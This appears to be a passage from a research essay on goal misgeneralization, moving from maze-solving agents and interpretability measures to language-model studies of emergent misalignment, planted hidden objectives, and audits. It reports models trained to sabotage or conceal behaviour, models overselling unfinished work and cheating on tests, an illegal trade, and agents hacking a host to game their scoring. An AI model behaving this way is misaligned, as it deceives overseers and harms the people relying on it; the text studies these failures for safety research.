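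A high coefficient shows that a layer matters but not what it does, so the experimenter would still have to find out that it detects cheese. The measure also misses information that the network holds but doesn't use. If later layers don't use a cheese detector at all, changing the detector has no effect on the loss, so its coefficient is zero. A probe, by contrast, could read the detector but not reveal that it was unused.

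### Measuring the response to a change in the data

A susceptibility measures how such a quantity would respond to a small change in the training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) developed the method for small language models. The idea comes from physics, where researchers learn about a material's internal structure from how it responds to an outside force.

For the mouse, let L₀ be the regret when the cheese is in the corner and L₁ the regret when it is on a random cell. A mixture with a share h of random positions has the regret

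L_h(w) = (1 − h)L₀(w) + hL₁(w)

Let M be a quantity of interest, such as the regret in training when only one layer's parameters vary. The random walk visits parameters with low regret more often, so changing h changes where it goes and therefore the average of M. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change:

χ = d⟨M⟩/dh = −k · Cov(M, L₁ − L₀)

Here ⟨M⟩ is the average of M along the walk, k sets how strongly the walk favours low regret, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The right-hand side follows from differentiating the average, and it lets the experimenter calculate the response from M, L₀ and L₁ recorded along one walk, without training a new network.

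Suppose the walk visits four settings of a layer equally often. Training regret at these settings is 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and L₁ − L₀ is 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Damaging this layer makes the mouse worse at reaching the corner but narrows the gap between the two kinds of maze. The covariance is −0.000125, so χ is 0.125 when k is 1,000. *Structural Inference* calls a positive χ suppression, meaning that the layer works against what the new data require, and a negative χ expression, meaning that the layer supports it.

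A layer that sends the mouse to the corner regardless of the cheese might therefore have a positive susceptibility to displaced cheese, while a layer that detects cheese might have a negative one. These values could change during training before the policy did, which would be an early sign that the network was starting to rely on the cheese or had stopped relying on it. But the experimenter has to choose which change in the data to measure, and would measure the response to a yellow key only if they had already thought of testing one.

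*Patterning* (2026) proposes reversing the calculation, starting with a desired change inside a network and finding the change in the data that would produce it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies susceptibilities to another kind of data and also measures them for data distributions other than the training distribution.

None of these studies concerns reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues measured the coefficient of the whole network that steers their mouse, and they propose the other methods as future work. They suggest measuring coefficients layer by layer to detect internal structure that the policy doesn't show, calculating susceptibilities to changes in the reward or the starting situations, and using patterning to adjust an agent's training situations automatically. Nobody appears to have tried these ideas on reinforcement learning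 agents yet.

The whole-network measurements suggest some of the difficulties of making a separate estimate for each layer. Each whole-network estimate used five random walks of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels in total. Elliott and colleagues had to choose the settings carefully. With some settings, the walk reached better parameters than the ones it started from, so it was in effect training the network. With others, it drifted to policies so poor that their regret carried little information. Repeating the estimate for each layer would multiply the computation, and a difference between layers would be meaningful only if it were larger than the noise.

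### Testing the methods where the answer is known

To score a method for finding objectives, researchers need networks whose objectives they already know. The simplest way is to train a chosen objective into a network, then give the network to people who don't know the objective.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, did this with a language model in 2025. They trained it to exploit systematic mistakes in the reward models that score language models during training, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated it. Several of the researchers also released a replica of the model so that others could test their own methods on it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

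One model is too few to compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. An AI system investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so they tested its behaviour rather than examining its internals.

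Anthropic has also tested its own audits by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not elsewhere. The researchers then ran another blind audit. Because a model can behave well in most situations, this design tests whether auditors look in the right ones. The three models were not trained to hide what they did, so they should be easier to find than a model that was.

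Success at finding planted objectives may not carry over to objectives that arise on their own. The best evidence comes from AuditBench, where success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the audits harder still. If the difficulty of an audit depends this much on how a behaviour was planted, it could be different again for an objective that nobody planted.

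A network may also store a planted objective differently from one it learned by accident. A designer who plants an objective can describe it in words and usually trains the network on many examples chosen to convey it. This may produce a compact representation that a probe or an edit can easily find. The maze network's tendency to go to the corner was a by-product of learning to reach cheese, so it may be spread over many small habits, with no single objective to find. If every model in an audit has a planted objective, the audit also can't show how often a method reports a wrong objective in a network that has none.

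On the other hand, weak agents don't conceal anything, which removes one of the main difficulties of the language-model audits. In a small world, an experimenter can also know the correct answer without planting an objective. In the open grid, for example, the experimenter can calculate what the mouse does in every situation, then give an analyst only the parameters and the training situations. The analyst would have to predict where the mouse goes when the cheese moves.

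The agents that Brown and Young trained to reach coloured shapes would suit a larger test, because their preferences are already recorded. Suppose an analyst receives the parameters of 20 agents and has to say which of 12 objects each one most prefers. If each object is equally likely to be the answer, an analyst who guessed would get five or more right about 2 percent of the time. Including untrained networks would show whether the analyst also finds preferences where there are none.

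## Evidence from language models

The maze agents started from random parameters and learned a single task, but a language model has already learned a great deal before anyone gives it a reward. Its developers first pre-train it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or on a reward. In controlled experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on data they have chosen and test how its behaviour changes on other kinds of input. Other evidence comes from people who use finished models for their work but don't control the training or see its data.

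### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

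The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time but gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only about 20 percent of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50 percent, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. Josep Curto, a data specialist who did not take part in the research, said that small models hardly change. That may depend on the training data, because other datasets have since produced stronger effects than insecure code.

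Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the team suggested that the effect depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions.

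Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong advice in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Training o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, also produced broad misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written example.

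### The broad rule and the narrow rule

At least two rules fit the 6,000 coding examples. One is to give harmful answers in general, and the other is to give them only when the user asks for code. The data cannot distinguish these rules because every example is a request for code, just as mazes with the cheese always in the corner cannot distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. Unlike the general rule, the narrow rule requires a way to keep the harmful behaviour out of all other conversations.

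According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by its efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters can lower the loss, and stable if disturbing the parameters does not raise the loss much. A penalty on large parameters favours efficiency, and a low local learning coefficient roughly corresponds to stability. The result therefore fits the view that training favours solutions that are simple in this sense.

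Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution that ordinary training might have missed. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than the other. The largest such difference shrank as they collected more test answers, so most of it was probably noise. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that were equally bad.

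In most of these experiments, a lower training loss went with more misalignment outside the training task. The opposite happened in the open grid, where further training moved the mouse from the corner to the cheese. The results differ because the financial data taught the model to give bad advice, so a lower loss meant it had learned to do so more thoroughly.

Emergent misalignment is limited evidence about wrong objectives because the researchers deliberately used bad training data, whereas goal misgeneralization requires a correct reward. The experiments show that when two rules fit the data, training can favour one that changes behaviour far outside the training examples, but they don't show that good data would lead to a bad rule.

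Some evidence comes from less artificial data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also caused it, to a lesser extent. One possible reason is that any further training can overwrite earlier safety training, an example of catastrophic forgetting. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o with no safety training.

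Wang and colleagues got weaker results from data written by people. Their models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or started out slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Adding data that penalises the broad rule

If a model learns the broad rule only because nothing in the training data contradicts it, adding ordinary conversations should stop the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both normally and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the conversation look more like the coding examples.

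| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding harmless data made the models learn something narrower, even when only a tenth of the data was harmless. It was still broader than "write insecure code when asked for code", because the models also gave harmful answers about money and other subjects when the format resembled the coding examples. Some misalignment of this kind remained when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

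The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data afterwards has similar limits. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as far as their tests could detect. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the Python format, about ten times the rate without it. At that rate, an evaluator who collected 300 independent answers with the Python format would have about a 29 percent chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

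### Whether the model takes on a character

The broad rule may be easy to learn because the model already contains most of it. Pre-training data include the words of many villains, and a model that predicts those words has to represent how villains behave. Fine-tuning could then make the model misaligned by strengthening this existing representation.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these was active in text from morally toxic characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned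 model's activations suppressed them.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four other models back to pre-training text. They searched a million web documents for the ones most closely connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model simply becomes an evil character. They ran the fine-tuning examples through the model as it was *before* fine-tuning and averaged the activations to get a centre μ. They then measured how far each test question was from this centre:

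distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

Here a is the list of the question's activations, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the centre. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

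Telling models to be evil did not produce the same pattern as fine-tuning them on insecure code, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil character. In four models, the instructions made answers more harmful on average than the fine-tuning did, but the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. Li and colleagues also found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice.

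They also tested whether one direction in the activations controls misalignment in every fine-tuned model. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.28 percent. If both models had become the same character, one would expect the second edit to lower the rate too.

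Other results depend on features of the data unrelated to whether the advice is good or bad, such as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on alternating rounds of bad and good financial advice. Forty examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment caused by bad advice, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

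Nearly all these studies use another language model to judge the answers. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.6. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but small differences between models are less reliable.

These findings rule out a simple switch between two characters, but they are consistent with pre-training having a large influence. Li and colleagues measured distance in the original model, so its existing representations partly determined how far the bad behaviour spread.

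### Two readings of deployed models

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from everyday use about how aligned current models are. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He bases this mainly on his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For example, when he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. He also often saw models cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks.

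Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes mostly from a mixture of habits that scored well in training, which resembles Turner's account of what reward does to a network. He doesn't think the models have coherent bad goals or sabotage work on purpose. He says his use is unusual because he often has models work alone on hard tasks that are difficult to check. He gave about a 70 percent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

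An employee of an AI lab replied publicly. The employee did not dispute Greenblatt's particular observations but argued that worse behaviour had not appeared. According to the employee, current models do not scheme against their training or oversight, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. They also do not game their training by modelling the training process and acting to get a high reward. Greenblatt agreed about admitting mistakes, but he was less sure about gaming and suspected that some OpenAI models had done it with moderate skill.

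Others go further and argue that models mostly try to do what people intend. They say that as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, models have become better at following instructions instead of drifting towards strange goals. They cite an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from colleagues. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions encouraged them. This suggests that the model had misjudged what its users wanted and was not pursuing a goal of its own.

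Critics of this view reply that clear instructions don't always help. One cited Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 percent of impossible coding tasks, even though it had been instructed to report such tasks and not to write code that merely passed the tests.

The two sides can disagree even about a single conversation. A user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and said that it invented them. The user thought the model had probably "known" that it could not read the file and had made its answer look good anyway. Someone else replied that a model that fails to read a file will naturally produce something that looks like the file's contents, with no intent to deceive. The same answer could come from pursuing one goal poorly or another competently, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

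*We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the research nonprofit METR found that the attack seemed to be part of an effort to learn how to exploit the system scoring the agents' cybersecurity tests.

### Why these observations do not test the claim cleanly

Testing whether training can produce a wrong objective from a correct reward requires a correct reward, but Greenblatt thinks the behaviour he describes is mainly caused by developers rewarding the wrong things on tasks that are hard to grade. For example, suppose a task ends with a difficult part that the model would get right 60 percent of the time. The grader rejects every failed attempt, but only 30 percent of the work that leaves the part out. If work that passes gets a reward of 1 and rejected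 work gets 0, the model's average reward is higher for leaving the part out (0.7) than for trying it (0.6).

A model that learns to leave out the difficult part of a task is doing what the specified reward favours, so the fault is in the reward, as it was with the claw that hovered in front of the ball. Greenblatt says he does not know how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks. Any such behaviour that remained would be better evidence about wrong objectives than what users see now.

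Outsiders also don't know what a language model's training data contained, whereas an experimenter can list every situation that the mouse's training covered. So when a language model cheats on a task, a user can't tell whether it is extending a habit to a new situation or repeating something that training rewarded many times. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

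Capable models may also recognize a test, which the mouse cannot do. If a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Test results can also mislead when a model is unaware of being tested. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained passed the standard questions because those questions did not resemble the bad training data.

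### What carries over from mazes

The basic argument about small losses does not depend on the size of the network, so it applies to language models as well as to networks that steer a mouse through a maze. Like the mice that kept blind spots after training with displaced cheese, the language models fine-tuned on mixed data kept their bad behaviour in conversations where the harmless data had not corrected it.

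The 1 to 10 percent thresholds from the mazes do not apply to language models. A developer couldn't easily calculate an equivalent share of distinguishing examples, because there is no complete list of the conversations in which two rules would lead to different answers.

The argument that training reaches a proxy first, because the proxy needs fewer components, may also be weaker for language models. Unlike the mouse's network, a language model represents what people want, and what a helpful or harmful person would do, before reward training starts. Reward training may therefore only need to strengthen the right representation, which would remove much of the proxy's advantage. Optimists about current models argue similarly that models learn what is good and bad from pre-training, and that a little further training pushes them towards the good.

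Emergent misalignment suggests that the same shortcut can also make behaviour worse. A few thousand bad examples can have a broad effect, probably because much of what they teach is already in the model. A model could also represent human goals without acting on them. In the Sokoban network, probes could read information that had little influence on the agent's moves. Similarly, a language model could predict what an honest colleague would do without doing it.

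Representing human goals also doesn't guarantee that following them is the simplest way for a model to get a low loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a rough rule that fits most of the training examples may need fewer effective parameters. In a pre-trained model, how much this matters depends on what training has to change as well as on how complex the finished behaviour is. If the model already represents the exceptions, training may not have to change much for the model to use them.

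The agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages are probably the closest small-scale comparison to language models. They kept preferences from the first stage that the second stage did not penalize. A language model's behaviour in situations that fine-tuning doesn't cover may also depend a good deal on pre-training. Experiments on maze agents that start from random parameters can't show what preferences pre-training would produce. A small language model with public pre-training data and a correct reward would be better to study, because researchers could check what it had learned before fine-tuning and which goals the reward did not rule out.
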